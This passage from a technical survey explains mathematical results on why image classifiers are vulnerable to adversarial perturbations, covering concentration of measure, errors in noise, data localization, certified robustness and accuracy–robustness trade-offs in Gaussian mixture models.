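Images are not standard Gaussian, but a generator can turn Gaussian inputs into images. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assume that the data come from such a generator, which takes a latent vector of k independent standard normal numbers and outputs an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth. In the simplest version of this assumption, moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some fixed number L.

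Any classifier of pictures then also divides up the latent space, since each latent vector leads to a picture and each picture to a label. The Gaussian inequality shows that most latent vectors lie close to one with a different label. Smoothness carries this over to the pictures: if two latent vectors are close, so are their images. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the proportion of pictures whose label changes within a distance r is at least

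1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(r/L)²/2).

At r = 2L this is more than 80%. If pictures are scaled to have the same average length as their latent vectors, about √k, then a change of 2L is relatively small when k is large and L is much smaller than √k. The number of latent coordinates matters here, not the number of pixels. With L = 1 and k = 100, a common number of latent coordinates at the time, 2L is still about a fifth of the average picture's length.

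The theorem holds regardless of the classifier's accuracy, but it guarantees only a changed label, which may be correct. It therefore applies to human vision too. If people are robust to all small changes, then photographs can't come from a smooth generator with many latent coordinates. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi state this consequence and suggest that realistic generators may have to be low-dimensional or discontinuous, for example by using a different function for each class.

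The same method covers perturbations that fool two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on a fraction δ of pictures, and no class contains close to half of the data, the guaranteed proportion of vulnerable pictures falls by only 2δ. This fits the early observation that images altered to fool one network often fool a second.

The theorem falls well short of explaining how fragile networks were in practice. With a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the bound shows that a quarter of pictures have a label-changing perturbation whose norm is at most 10% of a typical picture's. The corresponding measured figure for perturbation size was about 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. Part of the gap comes from the smoothness estimate, which has to allow for the places where the generator stretches distances most. In the latent space, where smoothness plays no role,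 the networks were only about four to six times more fragile than the bound requires.

Shafahi and colleagues replace the generator with an assumption about density. Their inputs lie in the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability density of each class never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. For a random input from that class, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or changes its answer within an ℓ2 distance r is at least

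1 − U · e^(−2πr²)/(2πr).

The proof starts from Gaussian inputs and applies Φ to every coordinate, producing inputs spread evenly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 0.4, so this map shortens all distances by a factor of at least 2.5, and sets in the cube grow at least that much faster than the Gaussian inequality requires. Inputs safe from the adversary therefore occupy very little volume, and the probability that an input from the class is one of them is at most U times that volume.

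With U = 1, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.97% of inputs, which is small compared with the length of a random point in the cube, about 32 at d = 3,072. But U can be enormous. Suppose that, within one class, each pixel value varies evenly over a range of width 1/2 instead of 1. The class then fills 1/2^d of the cube, so U = 2^3072, and the bound guarantees nothing until r reaches about 18. When there are thousands of pixels, even a mild restriction on each one makes the theorem uninformative about small distances.

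Higher dimension alone doesn't make classifiers more vulnerable. The CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels already showed this for ℓ∞ changes, and Shafahi and colleagues prove the ℓ2 counterpart for MNIST. If every pixel becomes a b by b block of copies, the unavoidable radius grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the image's ℓ2 length. Copying pixels adds dimensions but also confines the images to a smaller part of the cube, and the two effects cancel.

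The cube theorem is weak for ℓ∞ perturbations. It gives the same formula as for ℓ2, but an ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any image into any other, so only much smaller radii are interesting. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets do grow this slowly. For example, if a classifier's output depends only on whether one pixel is above 1/2, an ℓ∞ change of r affects only the inputs where that pixel is within r of 1/2, whatever the dimension.

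### Any concentrated distribution

The Gaussian, the sphere and the evenly filled cube share a property called concentration of measure. If a set contains at least half of the probability, expanding it by a relatively small distance leaves almost no probability outside. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) prove in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that this property is enough to make imperfect classifiers vulnerable, even without an exact isoperimetric inequality.

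Choose a distance r₁ so large that enlarging any set of probability at least 1/2 by r₁ leaves out less probability than the classifier's error rate. Their proof then has two steps:

1. Suppose that at least half of all inputs were further than r₁ from every error. Enlarging this set of distant inputs by r₁ would leave out less probability than the error set has, so the enlarged set would have to contain an error. That error would lie within r₁ of a distant input, which is a contradiction. So more than half of all inputs lie within r₁ of an error.
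2. The inputs within r₁ of an error now form a set with more than half of the probability. Enlarging this set by a further distance r₂ covers nearly all the rest.

For standard Gaussian inputs and an error rate of 1%, r₁ is 2.33, and a second step of the same size brings the coverage to 99% of inputs. The two steps total about 4.65, as in the worked example.

The theorem covers many non-Gaussian distributions. The d coordinates of an input can follow any distributions as long as they are independent, and the adversary can be limited by the number of coordinates it changes. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, the bound shows that changing 128 of 3,072 coordinates (4.2%) is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs. At d = 150,528, the required share falls to 0.6%. These percentages match those for Gaussian inputs, although here the adversary may replace each chosen coordinate with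 any value that coordinate can take.

More generally, Mahloujifar and colleagues show that for a large family of concentrated distributions, the perturbation needed to cause an error is of order 1/√d when inputs have length about 1, or √d when inputs have typical size d. The perturbation becomes negligible relative to the input even if the error rate shrinks as d grows, as long as it shrinks more slowly than exponentially in d.

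These theorems prove that a nearby error exists, but they don't give an attacker a way to find it. They would matter less for security if finding it took impractically long. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) largely resolves this problem for inputs with independent coordinates by giving attacks that run in polynomial time whenever the error rate is not negligibly small.

*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses the term intrinsic robustness for the greatest robustness that any classifier with at least a given error rate can achieve on a given data distribution. Calculating it requires finding the set of inputs with that probability whose probability grows least when all points within the perturbation limit are added.

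### Errors in noise around one image

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) take a single image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian distribution however images themselves are distributed, so the inequality applies to any classifier and any image. The only other assumption is that the noise doesn't change what the image shows.

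If a classifier gets a fraction p of the noisy copies wrong, with p below 1/2, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. At d = 3,072, the noise has a typical length of 5.5, more than 20 times that distance. In three dimensions, its typical length would be only 0.17, less than the 0.23 bound. A low error rate under random noise can therefore imply very short adversarial perturbations in high dimensions. Even an error rate of one in a million, too low to show up in a test with a few thousand copies, puts at least half of the copies within 0.48 of an error.

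Ford and colleagues compared this limit with five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they made 1,000 noisy copies, used PGD to search for the error nearest to each copy, and took the median distance. These distances were already close to the limit for the error rates they measured. PGD can miss the nearest error, which makes a network look somewhat closer to the limit than it is. Still, these networks could not have become much more robust on noisy images without making fewer errors on them.

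This is consistent with the large gap that Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi found, because the two limits use different information. Theirs uses only the sizes of the classes and would hold even for a perfect classifier. The noise limit uses the network's measured error rate on noisy copies of a particular image, and networks make many errors on noisy images. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For an image with an error rate of 22.5% in that noise, half of the noisy copies lie within 0.11 of an error.

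The inequality covers the noisy copies but not the clean image at their centre. For a classifier with a flat boundary, the clean image is also exactly −σΦ⁻¹(p) from the nearest error. With a curved boundary, the distance could be larger or smaller, so Ford and colleagues relied on measurements. They found the noise level at which 1% of copies were misclassified and compared it with the distance from the clean image to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images were near the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than predicted.

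With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one ImageNet panda picture a miniature poodle. That rate predicts a miniature-poodle error at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189, roughly as predicted. But when the search could choose any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

Robustness to attacks and robustness to noise usually improved together. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noise made attacks somewhat harder. Several published defences that other researchers had already broken did no better in noise than an undefended network. Ford and colleagues therefore recommend testing new defences on noise as a quick check. An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It resisted small ℓ∞ changes, but in noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinary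 network. Earlier work had found that this network applies a threshold to the pixel values, which removes small changes to each pixel and makes the network behave very differently from a classifier with a flat boundary.

### The premises of the argument

Apart from the result on generated images, which concerns changed answers, the inevitability theorems follow much the same pattern. The general argument has three premises:

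1. The classifier makes errors with some probability p on the inputs in question.
2. These inputs are spread out, so that enlarging any set of probability p by a distance that is small compared with a typical input captures most of the probability.
3. The adversary can make changes of that size, measured in the norm for which the second premise holds.

If all three are true, the adversary can reach an error from most inputs.

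The first premise is easy to accept for any classifier learned from a limited number of photographs. The spheres example shows that the premise can fail in principle, but only if the classifier's error rate is zero or falls exponentially with d.

The third is reasonable for ℓ2 changes, although a small perturbation can still be important. It is less certain for ℓ∞ changes, because the inequalities guarantee nearby errors in ℓ2 distance, and a classifier whose mistakes depend on a few coordinates isn't necessarily vulnerable in the ℓ∞ norm.

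The second premise, which researchers have also used to argue that robust networks must be large, is the most open to doubt. A small departure from the standard Gaussian, such as stretching one coordinate, is enough to break it. Suppose that 3,071 of 3,072 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and the last has standard deviation 20. The typical length of an input rises only from 55 to about 59. But if a classifier is wrong only on the 1% of inputs with the largest values of the last coordinate, its errors are now at least 46.5 away from half of all inputs, or about 79% of the typical length.

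Photographs and handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues used this to construct a set that contained 1% of MNIST digits and was an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from the rest of the data. By comparison, a network they trained misclassified 0.7% of digits, and the average distance to its errors was only 1.3. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) later estimated that, in most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, concentration explains only part of the error that the best robust models of the time made under attack.

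## Whether real data meet the assumption

The inevitability theorems assume that inputs are spread out, but photographs don't seem to be. Random pixel values almost never produce a photograph, so photographs can fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Whether this makes robust classifiers possible depends on how the classes are arranged within that part.

### Localized data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, defined what it means for data to fill very little space. A distribution of d-dimensional inputs is localized if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of the probability but has volume at most C·e^(−ad), where δ is small and a and C are positive constants. They called such distributions "concentrated", but *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) renamed them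 "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

The 2023 theorem concerns inputs in a ball of radius 1, far enough from its edge that no allowed perturbation leaves the ball. If some classifier has robust risk at most δ at ℓ2 radius r, then at least one class is localized with a = r. The proof has three steps:

1. If the robust risk is at most δ overall, it is at most δ for at least one class. Let A be the region where the classifier gives that class's label, and let S be the points of A whose whole perturbation ball lies in A. Then S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
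2. Enlarging S by r gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a lower bound on the volume of an enlarged set, then implies that the volume of S is at most (1 − r)^d times the volume of A.
3. Since (1 − r)^d is at most e^(−rd), the class is localized, with C equal to the volume of A.

At d = 3,072 and r = 0.01, S has less than a ten-trillionth of the volume of A.

This condition is weaker than it sounds. The inputs are all at least r from the edge of the unit ball, so they lie in a ball of radius 1 − r, which has at most e^(−rd) of the unit ball's volume. Any data that fit the theorem's setting are therefore localized at this rate, and a robust classifier only improves the constant C. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that C can be large. If 95% of pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of 5%, and the data need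 hardly be localized.

The 2024 paper has a similar theorem for an adversary who can change r coordinates by any amount, but with a volume bound of C·e^(−r²/d). The exponential factor is small only when r is well above √d. For r = 10 and d = 3,072 it is 0.97, so people's ability to ignore a few altered pixels implies almost nothing about how localized photographs are.

### Separation between classes

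Localization undermines the cube theorem by making the density limit U large. If most of a class's probability lies in a volume of C·e^(−ad), its density must reach about e^(ad)/C somewhere. The theorem multiplies U by a factor that shrinks like e^(−πr²), so it guarantees nothing until the distance r reaches about √(ad/π). That distance grows like √d, as does the length of the inputs, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything about changes that are small relative to the inputs.

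The published theorem gives the factor as e^(−2πr²), but Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that this is a misprint and that the proof gives e^(−πr²). With the correction, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples for a class that fills a cube of side 1/2 at d = 3,072 only once r reaches about 26, rather than 18.

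Data can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even when the theorem guarantees nothing about them, because shrinking the data into a tiny volume doesn't separate the classes. Suppose that two classes share a cube of side 1/2 and each fills half of it evenly. Both are localized, because the cube has only 1/2^d of the volume of the unit cube. If we stretch it by a factor of 2, it becomes the unit cube, and each class has U = 2. By the corrected theorem, at least 98% of inputs in at least one of the classes are then within an ℓ2 distance of 1 of a wrong answer. In the original cube this distance is 1/2, which is about 3% of the typical input length at d = 3,072.

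Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. They call data strongly localized if each class has a set that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2r of the other classes' sets. Some classifier then has robust risk at most δ + γ. It gives every point within r of a class's set that class's label. If an input is in its own class's set and more than 2r from the others, any allowed change leaves it within r of its own set and more than r from the others, so its label can't change. This argument uses only the distances between the sets, not their volumes.

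One of their examples shows how much separation can help robustness. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. In one class, the distances from a fixed point P, measured along the surface, are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The classifier checks whether an input is within 0.1 of P. An adversary who can move inputs by 0.01 along the surface succeeds on 10% of the first class, in any dimension. In high dimensions, the adversary almost never succeeds on the second class, because nearly all of it is about a quarter of the way around the sphere from P. The robust risk at a radius of 1% of the input's length therefore stays near 5%, however large d is.

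The theorem proves that a robust classifier exists but gives no general method for finding one. It also requires sets that nobody knows how to identify for photographs, so researchers have studied properties that are easier to measure.

### Pixel count and image complexity

Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by copying pixels leaves the best possible robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. They then trained networks on digits with 28, 56 and 112 pixels per side. After ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to fool. After adversarial training, the ℓ2 change needed to fool a network doubled each time the side length doubled, as the theorem predicts. The ordinary networks for enlarged digits were therefore easier to fool because of how they were trained.

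Digits enlarged to 56 pixels per side have 3,136 coordinates, close to the 3,072 of CIFAR-10 photographs, and both datasets have ten classes. Yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to image complexity. Neighbouring pixels in an enlarged digit are almost perfectly correlated, so the digits are packed into a small volume and U is very large. Photographs vary in more ways, so U is smaller and the theoretical limit on robustness may be stricter.

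The comparison shows that pixel count alone can't explain vulnerability. Photographs are also harder to classify without an attack, so the CIFAR-10 networks weren't necessarily near a theoretical limit.

### How fast an error set must grow

Researchers have also estimated concentration of measure directly, by searching for a slow-growing set of images and measuring its growth on new images. Any set found this way gives an upper limit on the unavoidable growth, which a better search may lower.

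*Empirically Measuring Concentration* covered dense clusters of images with boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the error set. On CIFAR-10, this set contained 14.2% of test images, and expanding it by an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 raised that to 29.2%. An adversarially trained network from 2018 misclassified 12.7% of unmodified images and 53.0% under attack at the same radius. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, the estimated lower limit on error under attack was 8.3% and the trained network's error rate was 10.7%, so this network seemed close to the best possible.

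*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* replaced the boxes with halfspaces and found sets that grow much less. The ℓ∞ distance from an input to a halfspace with weights w is the input's score divided by ‖w‖₁. For a halfspace to grow slowly, the images must therefore vary a lot along w while ‖w‖₁ is small. The method starts from the directions in which the data vary most and adjusts them to lower ‖w‖₁.

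| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Size of starting set | After enlargement, boxes | After enlargement, halfspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 1.2% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5–6% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| Standard Gaussian, d = 784, 1.0 | 5–6% | 89.8% | 26.4% |

The Gaussian row checks the method, because the exact answer for a starting set of 5% is known to be 25.9%. The halfspaces came close to this value, but the boxes were far off. The same paper extends the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians whose variance differs by direction. For ℓ2 changes of size up to r, a set of probability p grows to at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/s), where s is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation.

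On these estimates, concentration explains very little of the vulnerability of image classifiers. A classifier could misclassify 5% of CIFAR-10 images with only 6.3% of the images lying within 8/255 of an error. The MNIST network no longer looks close to the limit either. But even if a classifier exists whose errors all fall in the halfspace, training methods may not be able to find it. Real networks may also tend to fail on different images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) therefore re-estimates the limit for CIFAR-10 using people's uncertainty about each picture's label, and argues that this describes the limit more accurately than concentration alone.

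These results don't affect the argument about errors in noise around a single image, which doesn't depend on how images are distributed.

### The same pictures at higher resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and their concentration might change at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied this by shrinking large images to several sizes, so that the subject stayed the same while d changed. They used three tasks: recognising 15 kinds of vegetable seed, recognising 30 kinds of food, and identifying which of ten AI image generators made a picture.

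They first tested for localization, using images of 32 to 96 pixels per side. For each class, they fitted a box around all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λd) and solved for λ. The average λ for the seed classes rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side of the box (the geometric mean) shrank from 0.45 to 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. For food, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for AI-generated pictures from 1.28 to 2.70. With values this large, the cube theorem guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes that fooled their networks.

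The box has zero volume unless there are more images than coordinates, and a 96-pixel colour image has 27,648 coordinates. The seed collection has only 300 images per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. The box might have to be larger to hold many more genuine images.

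The test also provides little evidence that the classes are far apart, which a robust classifier needs. At 96 pixels, λ for a whole collection was between 1.86 and 2.46, at least 79% of the average λ for a single class. Most of the localization therefore comes from properties that all the images share. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test strong localization, which they consider generally intractable for real images.

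They then trained 192 networks on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. These combined four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods of cleaning the input. For each network, they found the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 to 400 pixels per side, this value fell by a factor of about 6 for food images and over 20 for AI-generated images, even for the most robust network at each size.

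Mean squared change is an average over the d coordinates, so it doesn't show how the total length of the perturbation changes as d grows. The table converts the results for the most robust networks into a typical change per coordinate (in brightness steps of 1/255) and an ℓ2 length.

| Task | Change per coordinate, 64 pixels | Change per coordinate, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
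|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI image generators | 2.2 steps | 0.4 steps | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The ℓ2 length of a successful attack grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while that of the images grew by a factor of about 6. Fooling the networks for larger images therefore took a perturbation that was longer overall but smaller at each pixel. At 400 pixels, the typical change that fooled the best generator-detecting network was too small for an ordinary image file to record.

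Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause this trend. But larger pictures don't make it unavoidable, by the same averaging argument as for copied pixels. A classifier could average its 400-pixel input down to 64 pixels and then use a network trained at that size, though the networks trained on larger pictures didn't learn to do this. It would lose the extra accuracy that fine detail provides, but it would withstand at least the same mean squared change as the small network, because averaging can't increase that change.

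### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

One possible reason is that high-resolution images have far more coordinates (their ambient dimension) than directions in which they vary substantially (their intrinsic dimension). Training data contain no information about how a classifier should respond to changes in directions in which the data never vary.

Suppose a linear classifier is trained on inputs with d = 3,072 coordinates, but only 100 of them ever vary and the others are always 0. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of an input, so the weights on the other 2,972 coordinates keep their random starting values. These weights don't affect the classifier's output on ordinary inputs, so accuracy tests can't detect them.

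An adversary can use all of them. If the starting weights are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, an ℓ∞ change of 0.03 in the constant coordinates moves the score by about 1.3. If there are 150,528 coordinates and the same 100 vary, a change of that size moves the score by about 9. Setting the unused weights to zero would remove this weakness without affecting accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, prove a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks. They distinguish attacks that keep the input within the set of possible data, which a person can notice, from attacks that move it outside that set, which a person can't. A larger gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions doesn't hurt accuracy on new data, but it makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable to attacks of the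 second kind. This would explain how images can become more localized while networks become more fragile, although the resolution experiments didn't test the explanation.

Extra coordinates can also protect a classifier. Suppose 48 independent Gaussian numbers determine an input, and each is copied into 64 coordinates, for a total of 3,072. A classifier can average the 64 copies of each number before deciding. An ℓ2 change of length r then moves the list of 48 averages by at most r/8, because the adversary has to spread the change over all the copies. More copies would lower this bound further. Under an ℓ∞ limit, as with the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, copying makes no difference to such a classifier.

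If the adversary can barely move the underlying numbers, the most accurate classifier based on them is also nearly the most robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, develop this idea for Gaussian mixture models and generalized linear models, in which the probability of a label depends on a weighted sum of the features. They show that when the inputs have a low-dimensional structure, a single model can be nearly optimal in both standard and robust accuracy. Without such structure, a classifier for two Gaussian classes may have to lose standard accuracy to gain robust accuracy. Their numerical experiments include one with a low-dimensional Gaussian model fitted to MNIST.

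### Robust accuracy on image benchmarks

The list of numbers underlying a real photograph is unknown, but a pretrained network can approximate it. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) start with an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They train it further so that these lists roughly follow a Gaussian mixture with one Gaussian per class.

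Their classifier gives each class a score based on the fitted Gaussian and chooses the highest. The gap between the two highest scores determines how far the encoded image can move before the label changes. Dividing that distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the encoder stretches small changes to the image, gives a safe radius for the image itself. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the calculated safe radius is at least r. The Gaussian fit need not be perfect, because if the encoded data differ from the mixture by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of κ, certified accuracy falls by at most √(κ/2), or 10 percentage points for κ = 0.02.

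The paper, from May 2026, compares the method with earlier ones based on randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Method | Standard accuracy | Certified, ℓ2 radius 0.25 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture in the encoder | 90.1% | 84.5% | 78.2% | 40.5% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 86.2% | 81.0% | 54.4% | 34.8% |
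| Ensemble of smoothed networks | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.2% | 39.5% |

The new method's lead is largest at a radius of 0.5, which is about 2% of a typical CIFAR-10 image's length. On ImageNet, the new method certified 45.7% of images at radius 1 and 31.1% at radius 2. The best method in the comparison, which cleans the image with a diffusion model before classifying it, certified 67.0% and 42.2%. However, it took 36 minutes per image, while the new method took under 3.

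The new method's figures are less certain than the word "certified" suggests, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the encoder's Lipschitz constant without proving a bound on it. If the estimate is too low for some image, the calculated radius is too large and an adversarial example may lie inside it. The certificates also cover only ℓ2 changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the usual setting for attacks on CIFAR-10, allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.7. Even at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, every method in the table certifies fewer than half of the images.

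## Two Gaussian classes: the price in accuracy and data

For two Gaussian classes, we can calculate exactly how much accuracy a classifier loses by being robust, and roughly how much more data it needs. In the simplest Gaussian mixture model, the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yμ plus noise. μ is a list of d numbers, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The inputs form one cloud around μ and another around −μ. An input's label depends only on which cloud it came from, so the label stays the same when an adversary moves the input.

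### Attacks on a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights w classifies x correctly when y(w·x) is positive. This product follows a normal distribution with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the ℓ2 norm of w. The standard error is therefore Φ(−w·μ/(σ‖w‖₂)).

An adversary with an ℓ2 limit of r can lower y(w·x) by r‖w‖₂, and one with an ℓ∞ limit of r can lower it by r‖w‖₁. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, give the resulting robust risk for any norm. For the two usual ones it is:

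- ℓ2 limit: Φ(−(w·μ − r‖w‖₂)/(σ‖w‖₂))
- ℓ∞ limit: Φ(−(w·μ − r‖w‖₁)/(σ‖w‖₂))

In the ℓ2 formula, the attack subtracts r/σ whatever the direction of w. The direction μ therefore minimises both the standard error and the robust risk, so the most robust classifier gives up no accuracy. Its standard error is Φ(−‖μ‖₂/σ) and its robust risk is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − r)/σ). Neither depends on d when ‖μ‖₂, σ and r are fixed. With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, σ = 1 and r = 1, the standard error is 0.13% and the robust risk is 2.3%.

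### The best classifier under an ℓ∞ attack

A simple attack gives a lower bound on the robust risk of every classifier, linear or not. The adversary picks one perturbation z of norm at most r, then moves every input with label 1 by −z and every input with label −1 by z. The two classes keep their shape, and their centres move to μ − z and −(μ − z). Every classifier has an error of at least Φ(−‖μ − z‖₂/σ) on these shifted classes, so its robust risk on the original problem is at least as large.

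The adversary's best choice of z brings the centres as close together as possible. Dan and colleagues restate a 2019 theorem by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, which shows that for this z the linear classifier with weights μ − z reaches the lower bound, so no classifier, linear or not, is more robust.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the best z moves every coordinate of μ towards zero by r, or all the way to zero if |μᵢ| is smaller than r. The most robust classifier ignores every coordinate where |μᵢ| is at most r and gives each remaining coordinate a weight of size |μᵢ| − r, with the same sign as μᵢ.

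Dan and colleagues compare two problems with σ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = 6. In one, every coordinate of μ equals 6/√d. In the other, the first coordinate is 6 and the rest are 0. Without an attack, the lowest possible error is about one in a billion in both. In the first problem, an ℓ∞ attack with r = 6/√d can move both class centres to the origin, so no classifier does better than guessing. In the second, the same attack at d = 3,072 raises the lowest possible error only to about two in a billion. We therefore can't infer how robust a classifier can be from the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier.

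### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In most problems, some coordinates carry a strong signal and others a weak one. Suppose σ = 1 and d = 3,072, with μ equal to 2 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in each of the other 3,071. The weak coordinates are almost useless individually, but together they contain more information than the strong one. An ℓ∞ attack with r = 0.15 can reverse the signal in all the weak coordinates at once.

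The table shows what happens as a linear classifier relies more on the weak coordinates. The strong coordinate has weight 1 throughout.

| Weight on each weak coordinate | Standard error | Robust risk, ℓ∞ radius 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| 0.005 | 0.03% | 15% |
| 0.05 (the direction of μ) | 2 in a billion | 98% |

The first row shows the most robust classifier possible, and the last shows the most accurate. More data would not remove this trade-off between robustness and accuracy, because every classifier in the table already uses the exact value of μ.

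Under an ℓ2 limit, the conflict appears when some coordinates are noisier than others. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) gives the best weight for coordinate i as μᵢ/(vᵢ + τ), where vᵢ is the coordinate's variance and τ is zero without an attack and increases with r. The most accurate classifier relies heavily on coordinates with little noise, even if their signal is small enough for an adversary to cancel. A larger τ shifts weight towards coordinates with a large signal.

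For example, suppose the first of two coordinates has mean 2 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.5 and variance 0.01. The most accurate classifier gives the second coordinate 25 times as much weight as the first. Its standard error is about 4 in 100 million, but its robust risk is 23% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The most robust classifier gives the second coordinate only 2.3 times as much weight. Its robust risk is 3.2%, and its standard error rises to 0.1%.

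These conflicts depend on how the signal and noise are spread across the coordinates. Javanmard and Mehrabi found that when inputs have a low-dimensional structure, a single classifier can be nearly optimal in both standard and robust accuracy.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

So far, we have assumed that μ is known. A learner has to estimate it from examples, and Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how many it needs in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They set ‖μ‖₂ = √d, so a typical coordinate of μ has size about 1, and let σ grow like d^(1/4). Their learner multiplies each training input by its label and uses the average of the n results as its weights. Each product equals μ plus noise, so the weights equal μ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n.

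When d = 10,000, σ = 5, and every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1, training on a single example leaves noise in each weight that is five times as large as the signal, but the classifier is still accurate. On a new input, the signal contributes about 10,000 to y(w·x) because the contributions from all coordinates have the same sign. The noise has random signs and mostly cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 2,550. The signal is 3.9 times as large, so the classifier mislabels about 0.004% of unperturbed inputs.

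The damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the learned weights, in which noise doesn't cancel. This norm is about 40,700, compared with 10,000 for the true μ, and nearly all the excess is noise. An attack with r = 0.5 therefore lowers y(w·x) by about 20,300, twice the signal. With the true μ as its weights, the classifier would lose only 5,000 to the same attack and would almost never be wrong.

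| Examples | Standard error | Robust risk, ℓ∞ radius 0.25 | Robust risk, ℓ∞ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | about 53% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | under 0.0001% | 7% | 99% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 0.002% | about 43% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 0.4% |

The values are typical ones, since they vary somewhat with the examples that the learner happens to see.

When noise dominates the weights, their ℓ1 norm is about 0.8dσ/√n. The attack cancels the signal, which is d, when 0.8rσ/√n = 1, so the learner needs more than about 0.64r²σ² examples. With σ equal to half of d^(1/4), this is 0.16r²√d, which grows with the square root of d. At r = 0.5, this is 4 examples for d = 10,000, about 16 for d = 150,528 and 400 for d = 100 million. In all three cases, a single example is enough for a standard classification error of 0.003% to 0.004%.

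### A limit for every learning algorithm

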